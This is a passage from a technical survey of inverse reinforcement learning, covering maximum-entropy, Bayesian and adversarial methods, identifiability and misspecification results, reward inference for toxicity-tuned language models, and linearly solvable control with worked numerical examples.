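where f(τ) lists the feature totals of trajectory τ, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

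The usual way to fit θ is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. If f̄ is the average of their feature totals, the average log-likelihood is θ·f̄ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is

(1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the average that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore f̄ − E_θ[f], the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. Each update raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more often than the model predicts, and fitting ends when the two sets of totals agree.

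Random dynamics complicate this. Suppose one action always gives a reward of −2 and another gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The 2008 method, as Fischer sets it out, averages exponentiated rewards over the outcomes. The gamble gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.5, and the certain action gets e⁻², or about 0.14. The model predicts that the agent will gamble 79% of the time, and making the bad outcome worse hardly changes that figure. A soft-optimal agent would value the gamble at its average reward of −5 and choose it 5% of the time.

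Ziebart's later *causal* version removes this attraction to risk. It maximises only the entropy of the agent's choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer derive it by maximising this entropy subject to matching the expert's feature totals. The multipliers that enforce the matching are the reward weights, and the resulting policy is soft-optimal. The gradient is again the observed totals minus the predicted ones, but the predictions now come from this policy. Both versions are closely related to linearly solvable control.

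### One update for the walker

The walker in the earlier example takes the lane on 62% of evenings, and the true rewards are −2 per step in the field and −1 per step in the lane. The features are the discounted numbers of steps in the field and in the lane. A trip across the field averages 1.10 field steps, and a trip by the lane has 1.71 lane steps.

When both weights are zero, the model predicts each route on half of the evenings. The calculation below uses a step size of 1.

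| | Field steps | Lane steps |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.38 × 1.10 = 0.42 | 0.62 × 1.71 = 1.06 |
| Predicted | 0.50 × 1.10 = 0.55 | 0.50 × 1.71 = 0.86 |
| Gradient, and new weight | −0.13 | +0.21 |

Under the new weights, the lane's total reward is about 0.50 higher than the field's, so the model predicts that the walker will take the lane on 62% of evenings. One update has reproduced the behaviour almost exactly, and with further updates the weights settle at −0.13 and 0.20. But these are far from the true rewards, and the model gives walking in the lane a positive reward. If roadworks add a third stretch to the lane, the model predicts that the walker will take it on 65% of evenings, when the correct figure is 44%.

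The weights that fit the 62% form a line. Every gradient is perpendicular to that line, so the search ends at the point on the line closest to where it started. The reward therefore depends on the starting point in this case, although maximum entropy determines which policy the model predicts.

### Bayesian methods

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards. It begins with a prior P(R), which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the demonstrations D, and combines it with the probability of the demonstrations under each reward:

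P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R).

If the data can't distinguish between two rewards, P(D|R) is the same for both, so their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior. Suppose the prior for each of the walker's two rewards is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even after unlimited evenings, the posterior means are −0.13 for the field and 0.20 for the lane, with standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.54. The 95% interval for the lane's share after roadworks is 47% to 80%, just above the true 44%.

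With the same data, a prior centred on −1 for both rewards, chosen because walking takes effort, gives means of −1.29 and −0.54 and an interval from 34% to 70%. An advantage over the gradient method is that the observer can tell from the width of the interval not to trust the forecast, provided the prior is wide enough.

A prior can also describe how rewards vary between states. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun combine the maximum-entropy likelihood with a prior under which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The method also learns which features matter and returns the most probable reward rather than a full posterior.

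They tested it on grids of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects. Being near one colour was bad, unless a second colour was also near, which made it good. No weighted sum of the distances to the objects can express this rule. From 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that performed as well as the true one and also worked well on new grids. The linear maximum-entropy method did worse.

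Full Bayesian inference has been harder to scale. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states. Some recent work postpones choosing a reward. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, studies how to estimate the whole feasible set of rewards from recorded data.

### Solving the forward problem again and again

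A maximum-entropy method needs the soft-optimal policy for the current weights to compute the predicted feature totals, so it solves the forward problem again after each small change to the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also solves the forward problem in each round, and a Bayesian method solves it for each reward whose probability it evaluates. Ng and Russell's linear programme avoids this repetition when the observer knows the whole policy, because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward.

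Solving the Bellman equation again after each weight update takes a lot of computation. For a pendulum on a grid of 10,000 states, one pass through the equation can take 100 million operations. With γ = 0.99, reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes about 460 passes, so a thousand weight updates require about 46 trillion operations. Route choice models need even more, because the value of being at a junction depends on the traveller's destination, and the equation has to be solved for each one. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) list these repeated solutions among the main limits on such models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They suggest starting each solution from an earlier one and sharing approximate values between destinations.

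### Sampling and classifiers

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, replaces the exact calculation of Z with an estimate from samples. If a policy generates trajectories with probabilities q(τ), the average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over many of them approximates Z. The method alternates between improving this policy slightly and updating the reward, so it never has to solve a forward problem to completion. The estimate becomes unreliable if the policy rarely generates trajectories that score highly under the current reward, because a few samples then account for nearly all of the average.

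Adversarial IRL replaces the estimate of Z with its classifier, which computes the probability that a choice came from the demonstrator as

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function being trained. The best possible f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. The learner then receives log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, as its reward.

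Suppose the learner takes the lane on 50% of evenings and the walker takes it on 62%. The learner receives a reward of log(0.62/0.50) = 0.22 for the lane and log(0.38/0.50) = −0.27 for the field, so it shifts towards the lane. Both rewards reach zero when its choices match the walker's.

An unrestricted f therefore ends up as log π, the reward that can explain any policy. To get a more useful reward, adversarial IRL splits f into a reward and a shaping term, which requires the strong assumptions described earlier, such as a state-only reward. Training a policy and a classifier against each other can also be unstable. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls such adversarial networks "fiddly", though they produce impressive results in imitation. According to Gleave and Toyer, both guided cost learning and adversarial IRL have scaled to continuous control tasks in MuJoCo, a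 physics simulator.

### Classification followed by regression

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* has no loop over candidate rewards. It first trains a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. With the average reward over a chosen mix of actions μ set to g(s) in each state, as before, the remaining task is to solve

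Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')]

where a' is drawn from μ. This equation has no maximum over actions and no unknown reward in it. It is the equation for evaluating a fixed policy, so ordinary regression can solve it approximately by repeatedly predicting the right-hand side from s and a. The reward is then Q(s,a), minus the average of Q over μ in that state, plus g(s).

In the earlier example with states A and B, the agent stays or moves with equal probability, so log π is −0.693 everywhere, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the observer sets the reward for staying to 0 in A and 1 in B.

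- For staying, Q(A) = −0.693 + 0.9Q(A), which gives −6.93. In B the equation is Q(B) = −1.693 + 0.9Q(B), which gives −16.93.
- For moving, Q is −0.693 + 0.9 × (−16.93) = −15.93 in A and −1.693 + 0.9 × (−6.93) = −7.93 in B.
- The reward for moving is −15.93 + 6.93 = −9 in A and −7.93 + 16.93 + 1 = 10 in B.

This is the earlier deposit reward, shifted by a constant. The observer could try a different g without estimating the policy again.

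The logarithm is the weak point because it magnifies small errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If an action has probability 0.001 and the classifier estimates 0.002, log π is wrong by 0.69, and the error spreads to other states through Q. An earlier method, DeepPQR, is especially vulnerable to such errors because it relies on a single reference action that must appear often in the data. In the paper's experiments, the new method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR and remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

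### How quickly the estimates improve

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove faster convergence rates than earlier work for maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure error in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's and learner's trajectory distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. With n demonstrations, the gap between the learner's divergence and the lowest that the features allow shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds on the learner's excess loss shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduced them only tenfold.

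In 2024, Foster and colleagues had already proved a comparable 1/n guarantee for copying the demonstrator's actions with supervised learning. The new result closes a gap in the theory of IRL, but it doesn't show that inferring a reward reduces the amount of data needed for imitation.

The theorem also bounds the error in the reward weights, by showing that ΔᵀHΔ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where Δ is the difference between the estimated weights and the best-fitting ones and H is the matrix of second derivatives described earlier. This measure weights an error by how much it would change behaviour, so errors that behaviour can't reveal don't count. The theorem therefore bounds error in behaviour, and error in the reward only so far as behaviour reveals it. For the walker, the difference between the true rewards of −2 and −1 and the fitted values of −0.13 and 0.20 has a length of about 2.2,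 but its size in this measure is practically zero.

Within those limits, the result holds even if the demonstrations don't cover every state. It also holds if no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly, although the target is then only the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when some weights fit exactly and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

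They also show that two ways of fitting, often treated as the same, can give different results when the environment is random and data is limited. Suppose the walker happened to get stuck in the mud unusually often during the recorded evenings. Matching feature totals counts the extra steps as if the walker had been more willing to cross the field, while maximising the likelihood of the walker's choices ignores them. With unlimited data the two methods agree. The likelihood avoids this source of noise, but unlike feature matching, it is not in general a convex problem in the reward weights, so a search can stop at a poor solution.

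*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the error in the reward itself, with one term for errors in the estimated policy and another for errors in Q. The bound is relative to the reward that satisfies the user's choice of μ and g, so if the agent's actual average rewards differ from g, more data will bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

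## Whether the recovered reward is the agent's own objective

Every method described so far infers a reward from the agent's actions by assuming a choice rule, which states how the agent selects actions given a reward. If the assumed rule is wrong, the method still returns a reward, but the mistake causes errors in that reward.

Suppose a corridor forks into a left branch that ends in one door and a right branch that ends in ten, with nothing good or bad behind any of them. An agent takes each branch half the time. An observer who assumes the agent is soft-optimal, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, expects it to go right 89% of the time, because the entropy bonus makes a free choice among ten doors worth log 10, or 2.3. To explain the even split, the observer could conclude that the agent receives a reward of −2.3 for using any of the ten doors. But the agent may not mind those doors and may just attach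 no value to having options.

A soft-optimal model can fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit doesn't show that the agent is soft-optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that when the agent follows some other rule, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming any choice rule. They call the rule a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in their analysis knows the policy and environment perfectly, so more data can't help.

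Any reward is then compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. For a walker who takes the lane every evening, the compatible pairs include:

- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for the lane and 0 for the field
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for the lane and 0 for the field
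- a planner that takes the lane whatever the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere.

A walker who takes the lane could be fully rational and earn 1 for it, or as irrational as possible and lose 1 for it. The same reversal works for any planner p and reward R. If p turns R into the policy π, then a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p turns −R into π. Someone who loves mud and always acts against their own interests therefore behaves exactly like someone who hates mud and acts sensibly.

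Watching the agent in other environments doesn't help here, because the mud-lover and the mud-hater would make the same choices in every environment, though it removes much of the ambiguity when the choice rule is known. An assistant who wants to help the walker also can't hedge between the possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy the assistant follows will, under some reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

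### Whether simplicity picks out the intended pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove these pairs, even though most of them look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward produces the policy, so adding one short instruction to a program for the pair gives a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three contrived pairs needs only a program for the policy and a few more instructions, so its complexity is within a small constant of the lowest possible. Flipping the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

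The size of the constant depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the program for the intended pair is the single character "0". Even a small constant can matter, because a common form of simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make a pair about 1,000 times less likely. If a robot's behaviour comes from a short program that plans for a reward of 1 at its charger, the shortest description of its policy is probably that program, and the contrived pairs have to add instructions to it. Simplicity would then favour the intended pair over the contrived ones. It would still be a poor guide to the sign of the reward, since a language could have "minimise" and "cost" as basic terms just as easily as "maximise" and "reward".

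Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for humans, the intended pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are, and that the policy doesn't contain this information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the account would need a separate figure for each. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational. This evidence shows that judgements of rationality vary, but it is weaker support for the claim that nothing about a person, including how their brain works, could settle which judgement is right.

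Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the contrived pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three in the list, but not a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and a reward for following π in the other half.

### What could separate the planner from the reward

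Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about the planner or the reward, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

Soft-optimality is one such assumption, and a strong one. It treats mistakes as random, so a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Researchers have therefore built specific biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues, for instance, modelled people who discount hyperbolically, which makes them impatient about short delays but fairly patient about long ones. This approach works only for biases the researcher already knows about.

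The planner can also be learned from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same records brings back the problem of contrived pairs.

Asking people what they want does not by itself reveal their objective, because their answers are part of their policy and a contrived planner can explain them too. The answers help once the observer assumes that people usually report their wishes honestly. This is a normative assumption, but a more plausible one than perfect rationality.

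Knowing how the agent works internally can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, and Bob is unlikely to have it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain the call.

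If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to find her objective. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds 50%, she is playing for money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she is trying to lose. To draw either conclusion, the observer must know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Variables in a brain have no labels, so the observer would first have to work out what each signal represents.

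### Which mistakes about the agent do harm

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, but in practice an observer usually assumes a particular choice rule and hopes that it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in that rule are tolerable. In their setup, the agent follows a rule g, the observer assumes a rule f, and with unlimited data the observer finds a reward that produces the agent's behaviour under f. They ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

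The analysis covers perfectly optimal, soft-optimal and *Boltzmann-rational* agents. A Boltzmann-rational agent differs from a soft-optimal one only in that it calculates the value of each action as if it will act perfectly from then on. It would choose evenly at the fork in the corridor, because it gets no bonus for having options. The table shows what the observer can still rely on after each kind of mistake.

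| Observer's mistake | Assumes Boltzmann-rational | Assumes soft-optimal | Assumes perfectly optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount of randomness | Ranking of all policies | Ranking of all policies | Nothing |
| Wrong rule, but the best actions are still the most likely | Best policies only | No general guarantee | Nothing |
| Wrong discount factor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wrong dynamics | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

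A mistake about the amount of randomness is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. If the observer needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann-rational assumption also works for agents that follow many other rules. Under this assumption, the observer infers that the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one, which is correct for any rule that makes the best actions the most likely. An observer who instead assumes perfect optimality infers that every action the agent uses is a best action, so any departure from optimality leads to the wrong conclusion.

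The results for the discount factor and the dynamics matter more in practice, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that nothing guarantees this. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences, such as scale, that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that the rewards are nearly unrelated. If the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, no one can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

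The deposit reward from the earlier example shows why. Suppose the agent in A and B is indifferent between its actions and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. A reward that subtracts 890 for entering B and returns 1,000 one step later then fits the records, because the refund, discounted at 0.89, exactly offsets the deposit. At the agent's actual discount factor of 0.9, the refund is worth 900, so under this reward the agent should prefer to enter B. With a large enough deposit and refund, any error in the discount factor can produce an arbitrarily strong preference.

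Errors in the dynamics can be magnified in the same way if the reward depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose the observer believes that each step in the muddy field leads home with probability 0.8. A bonus of 100 for getting home and a penalty of 400 for staying stuck then average out to zero, so adding both to the recovered reward leaves the fit unchanged. If the real probability is 0.79, the two average −5 per step, which is more than twice the walker's actual dislike of mud.

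These worst cases depend on the method returning a reward with huge terms that nearly cancel, which a method that prefers small or simple rewards would not normally do. Suppose an observer of the walker who chooses the lane on 62% of evenings correctly fixes the lane's reward at −1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9. The inferred reward for the field is then −2.01 instead of −2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is among those allowed. Some restrictions help only in a trivial way. For example, if just one transition in the environment has a non-zero reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

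Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking entirely. Such a reversal matters little when the preferences are weak. A soft-optimal walker who prefers the lane to the field by 0.001 takes the lane on 50.025% of evenings, and one who prefers the field by 0.001 takes the lane on 49.975%. An observer could easily confuse the two and reverse the ranking, but acting on the wrong ranking would reduce the walker's reward by only 0.001 per evening. The distance measure does not reflect the strength of preferences, so it assigns this error the maximum value.

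The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how large the errors usually are. Experiments give some idea. In work cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues simulated many biases from the psychological literature and found that wrong models of the agent could lead to large errors in the reward, but that the errors became smaller as the models improved.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

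An agent chooses according to the dynamics it believes in, which may not be the real ones. Suppose the walker doesn't mind mud, so a step in the field and a step in the lane both have a reward of −1. But the walker believes that each step in the field has only a 20% chance of leading home, when the real chance is 80%. With λ = 1, the walker takes the lane on 82% of evenings to avoid a long struggle that would rarely happen. An observer who assumes that the walker knows the real odds, and who fixes the lane's reward at −1, infers a reward of −2.93 for the field and so mistakes the false belief for a strong dislike of mud.

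The mistake matters if someone tells the walker the real odds. The walker's use of the lane then falls to 35%, but the observer expects no change because the observer assumed the walker already knew the odds.

Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities *rational expectations*. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption and explain why it is hard to do without. In the example with states A and B, the policy provides two numbers, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor. Behaviour alone can't determine them all, so the researcher has to fix some to infer the others.

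Most studies fix the beliefs and infer the reward, but the reverse is possible when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gains 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, they could infer from the direction of each serve how the player thought direction affected the chance of winning. The method would fail for a player who also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves, because the effect of that enjoyment would be attributed to overconfidence.

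Researchers can recover some of the other unknowns under further assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that the discount factor can be inferred from behaviour if expectations are rational and the reward satisfies certain restrictions. They also report that some forecasts are reliable even when the reward is only partly determined, so a researcher may not need to separate beliefs from preferences completely.

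Facts that the agent knows and the observer doesn't can have the same effect as false beliefs. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can absorb errors in the recorded journey or the effect of unavailable routes. If a farmer locked the gate to a muddy field on most evenings, an observer who didn't know this would conclude that the walker disliked mud.

### Language models with a known training reward

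Nobody can check a reward inferred for a person or animal against the real one. This check is possible for a language model trained by reinforcement learning, because its developers know what reward they used. The dynamics are also known exactly. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the longer text.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained a classifier to score the toxicity of text, fine-tuned two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to produce text with low scores, and then tried to infer this reward from the models' outputs. Their inferred reward is a weighted sum of the features with which a language model represents a text internally. They fitted the weights to pairs of outputs, each with a non-toxic text from the fine-tuned model and a toxic text from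 the original model. The fit raises the score of the non-toxic text above that of the toxic one and penalises a pair in the wrong order twice as heavily.

A small demonstration used 500 short sentences that each described something with an adjective. Half of the sentences were toxic. The inferred reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, so a quarter of its positive classifications were wrong and it missed a tenth of the actual positives. Its rank correlation with the correct ordering was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship. The training reward depended on little more than whether the adjective was on a list of toxic words, so predicting the label was almost the same as recovering the reward.

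In the main experiment, the inferred rewards classified texts as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. These figures measure how well the inferred rewards predict human labels, not how closely they match the training reward. The training reward was slightly less accurate, so the inferred rewards must disagree with it about some texts.

The choice of pairs also supplied much of the answer. One text in each pair was toxic and the other was not, so an ordinary classifier trained on the same pairs would have learned to detect toxicity without any assumption about what the model was optimising. A harder test would use all the outputs of both models, unsorted, and check whether the method could identify toxicity as the target of the fine-tuning.

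Joselowitz and colleagues also fine-tuned new models with the inferred rewards. On toxicity benchmarks, these models did as well as or better than models trained with the original reward. The inferred rewards are therefore useful for reducing toxicity, but many other rewards could be useful too. For instance, a reward that also penalised slang might reduce toxicity just as much.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian IRL to the same kind of problem. The distribution over rewards narrows over successive rounds of evidence. The remaining uncertainty helps identify prompts unlike those in the data, for which the inferred reward is unreliable. The method can also reveal when the reward relies on a spurious shortcut. Training a model with the refined reward reduced toxicity by about as much as training with the true reward.

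A distribution over rewards deals with overconfidence better than a single estimate, but a narrow distribution shows only that the evidence favours one reward under the assumed choice rule. If that rule is wrong, more evidence can narrow the distribution around the wrong reward. The reduction in toxicity, like the retraining results of Joselowitz and colleagues, measures how useful the reward is for training, not how closely it matches the original.

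## Linearly solvable control and its direct inverse

Linearly solvable control is a class of problems in which an agent incurs a fixed penalty for pushing a system away from what it would do on its own. The observer has to know both this penalty and the system's undisturbed behaviour, which is more than most IRL methods assume. With this knowledge, the observer can compute the agent's cost function from its movements without ever solving the forward problem. *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced the discrete version of the class, and Kappen independently developed a continuous one. *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (Ha and Choi, 2016) bases its multiscale method on this class.

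Researchers in this field work with costs, so v(x) now stands for the expected future cost from state x, and lower values are better.

### Control as a change of probabilities

The continuous system has the form

dx = f(x) dt + G(x)(u dt + σ dω)

where f is the drift, u the control and ω Brownian motion. The agent's cost per unit of time is

q(x) + |u|²/(2σ²).

Here q(x) is the cost of being in state x, which the observer wants to learn, and the second term is the control cost. The agent minimises its long-run average cost, without discounting.

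The general model of a noisy system described earlier had separate matrices for control and noise, B and C. Here both act through G(x), so noise can push the system only in directions the agent can also push it. A cart on rails fits this model if its motor and the random bumps both push it along the track, but a boat in gusty crosswinds does not fit if its propeller can't push it sideways. Todorov (2009) acknowledges in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* that this restriction is a significant limitation.

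The control penalty also depends on the noise. If σ doubles, the penalty for the same control input falls to a quarter. An engineer designing a controller can partly compensate by rescaling q, but an observer has to assume that this penalty describes the agent.

Suppose the observer records the system at intervals of length h. Without control, the next state is approximately normal, with mean x + hf(x) and covariance hσ²GGᵀ. This distribution is the passive dynamics, p(x'|x). A control u shifts the mean by hGu without changing the covariance, and the resulting distribution is the controlled dynamics, π(x'|x).

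The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π‖p) measures how far the agent has changed the probabilities. It is the average of log(π/p) when the next state comes from π. For two normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and means a distance d apart, it equals ½dᵀΣ⁻¹d. Substituting d = hGu and Σ = hσ²GGᵀ makes G cancel and leaves

D(π‖p) = h|u|²/(2σ²).

This is exactly the control cost over a time h. For example, in one dimension with G = 1, σ = 1 and h = 0.1, a control of 2 moves the mean by 0.2 and has a cost of 0.2. The agent's total cost for a step is therefore hq(x) + D(π‖p).

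This expression no longer contains the control u, so it also makes sense for a finite set of states. There the agent chooses the probabilities π(x'|x) directly, but it can't move to any state that has zero probability under p. The agent has more freedom than in the continuous system, where it can shift the distribution of the next state but not change its shape. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, report that the extra freedom does not change the optimal control as h shrinks to zero.

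### A linear Bellman equation

Let c be the average cost per step under the best policy, and let v(x) measure how much more or less than the average the agent expects to pay if it starts from x. The Bellman equation is then

v(x) + c = hq(x) + min over π of [ D(π‖p) + Σ π(x'|x) v(x') ].

The minimum here has a formula, whereas in most control problems it has to be found by searching over actions. The *desirability* of a state is z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is high where future costs are low. Let G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x') be the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. The square brackets distinguish G[z](x) from the matrix G(x).

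Since v = −log z, the expression in the Bellman equation's brackets equals

Σ π(x'|x) log[ π(x'|x) / (p(x'|x) z(x')) ].

The products p(x'|x) z(x') add up to G[z](x) rather than 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing them by G[z](x) turns them into probabilities, and the expression becomes the divergence of π from this new distribution, minus log G[z](x). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

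π(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x)

and the minimum is −log G[z](x). Putting this into the Bellman equation gives v(x) + c = hq(x) − log G[z](x). Changing the signs and taking exponentials gives

exp(−c) z(x) = exp(−hq(x)) G[z](x),

which is linear in z.

Todorov illustrates the policy with a coin toss in which heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The coin is fair by default, but the agent can bias it at an additional cost. The desirabilities of heads and tails are 0.37 and 1, so the best probability of heads is 0.37/1.37, or 27%. The cost of this bias is 0.11, and the average cost from heads is 0.27. The total of 0.38 is lower than the 0.5 for leaving the coin fair or the 0.69 for guaranteeing tails.

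To solve the forward problem, one can write the equation in matrix form and repeatedly multiply a starting guess for z by the matrix, rescaling as needed. The result converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, exp(−c). In Todorov's test with a car on a hill, this was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, two standard ways of solving the ordinary Bellman equation. If the task ends at a goal, c disappears and solving one system of linear equations gives z. Discounting future costs makes the equation nonlinear again.

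The agent in these problems behaves like a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 whose actions are next states and who incurs a higher cost for transitions that would rarely happen by chance. This follows because D(π‖p) is minus the entropy of π plus the average of −log p(x'|x). Inferring costs under this model therefore still requires assuming a particular choice rule, with the risks that carries.

### Inferring the value function from transitions

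*Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) presents OptV, an algorithm for the inverse problem. OptV needs the passive dynamics and a set of recorded transitions from one state to the next, but not complete trajectories or the actions taken.

Under the optimal policy, a transition from x to x' has log-probability

log p(x'|x) − v(x') − log G[z](x).

The first term does not depend on v. Adding up the others over the whole record and reversing the sign gives the function that OptV minimises:

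L(v) = aᵀv + bᵀ log(P exp(−v)).

Here a and b are the counts of arrivals in and departures from each state, and P is the matrix of passive transition probabilities. L is convex in v, so a search over v can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Dvijotham and Todorov also tried searching over z, in which L is not convex, and that search was slower and prone to local minima.

The derivative of L with respect to v(y) is

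a(y) − Σ b(x) π(y|x)

where the sum runs over x. This is the number of observed arrivals in y minus the number that the current v predicts. If the agent arrives in y more often than predicted, the algorithm lowers v(y) and so makes y more desirable. Maximum-entropy IRL has a gradient of the same form, but it has to solve the forward problem to make its predictions. OptV can read them off the policy formula because the value function is the very thing it adjusts.

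Once the search has found v, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the state cost:

hq(x) = c + v(x) + log G[z](x).

The observer cannot recover c from behaviour, because adding a constant to every state's cost leaves the best policy unchanged. In tasks that end at a goal, the formula has no c, and the observer can also recover the level of the costs before the goal, because adding a constant cost per step makes the agent hurry.

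### A two-state example

Suppose a system with states A and B moves to each with probability 0.5 when left alone. When an agent controls it, it moves to B in 80% of the recorded transitions from each state. Let h be 1.

Since the passive probabilities are equal, the policy formula gives π(B|A)/π(A|A) = z(B)/z(A). This ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so v(A) − v(B) = log 4 = 1.386. G[z] is the same in both states because they have the same passive dynamics, so q(A) − q(B) is also 1.386. If the state cost of B is zero, the average state cost is 0.277 per step, all from time spent in A, and the average control cost is 0.193 per step.

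Now suppose that B is followed by B only 60% of the time, while A is still followed by B 80% of the time. The moves from A require z(B)/z(A) to be 4, but the moves from B require it to be 1.5, so no state cost fits both exactly. Such conflicts are also common in larger systems. If each of n states can lead to every other, the policy contains n(n − 1) independent numbers, but v has only n − 1 with which to fit them.

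OptV returns an answer even in this case. Over a long record, two-thirds of the arrivals are in B, so the algorithm estimates that the agent moves to B 67% of the time from both states and that the costs differ by log 2, or 0.693. An agent that behaved this way would produce the same arrival and departure counts, and therefore the same L, so the observer has to compare the predicted and recorded transitions from each state separately to notice the poor fit.

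### States that the agent never visits

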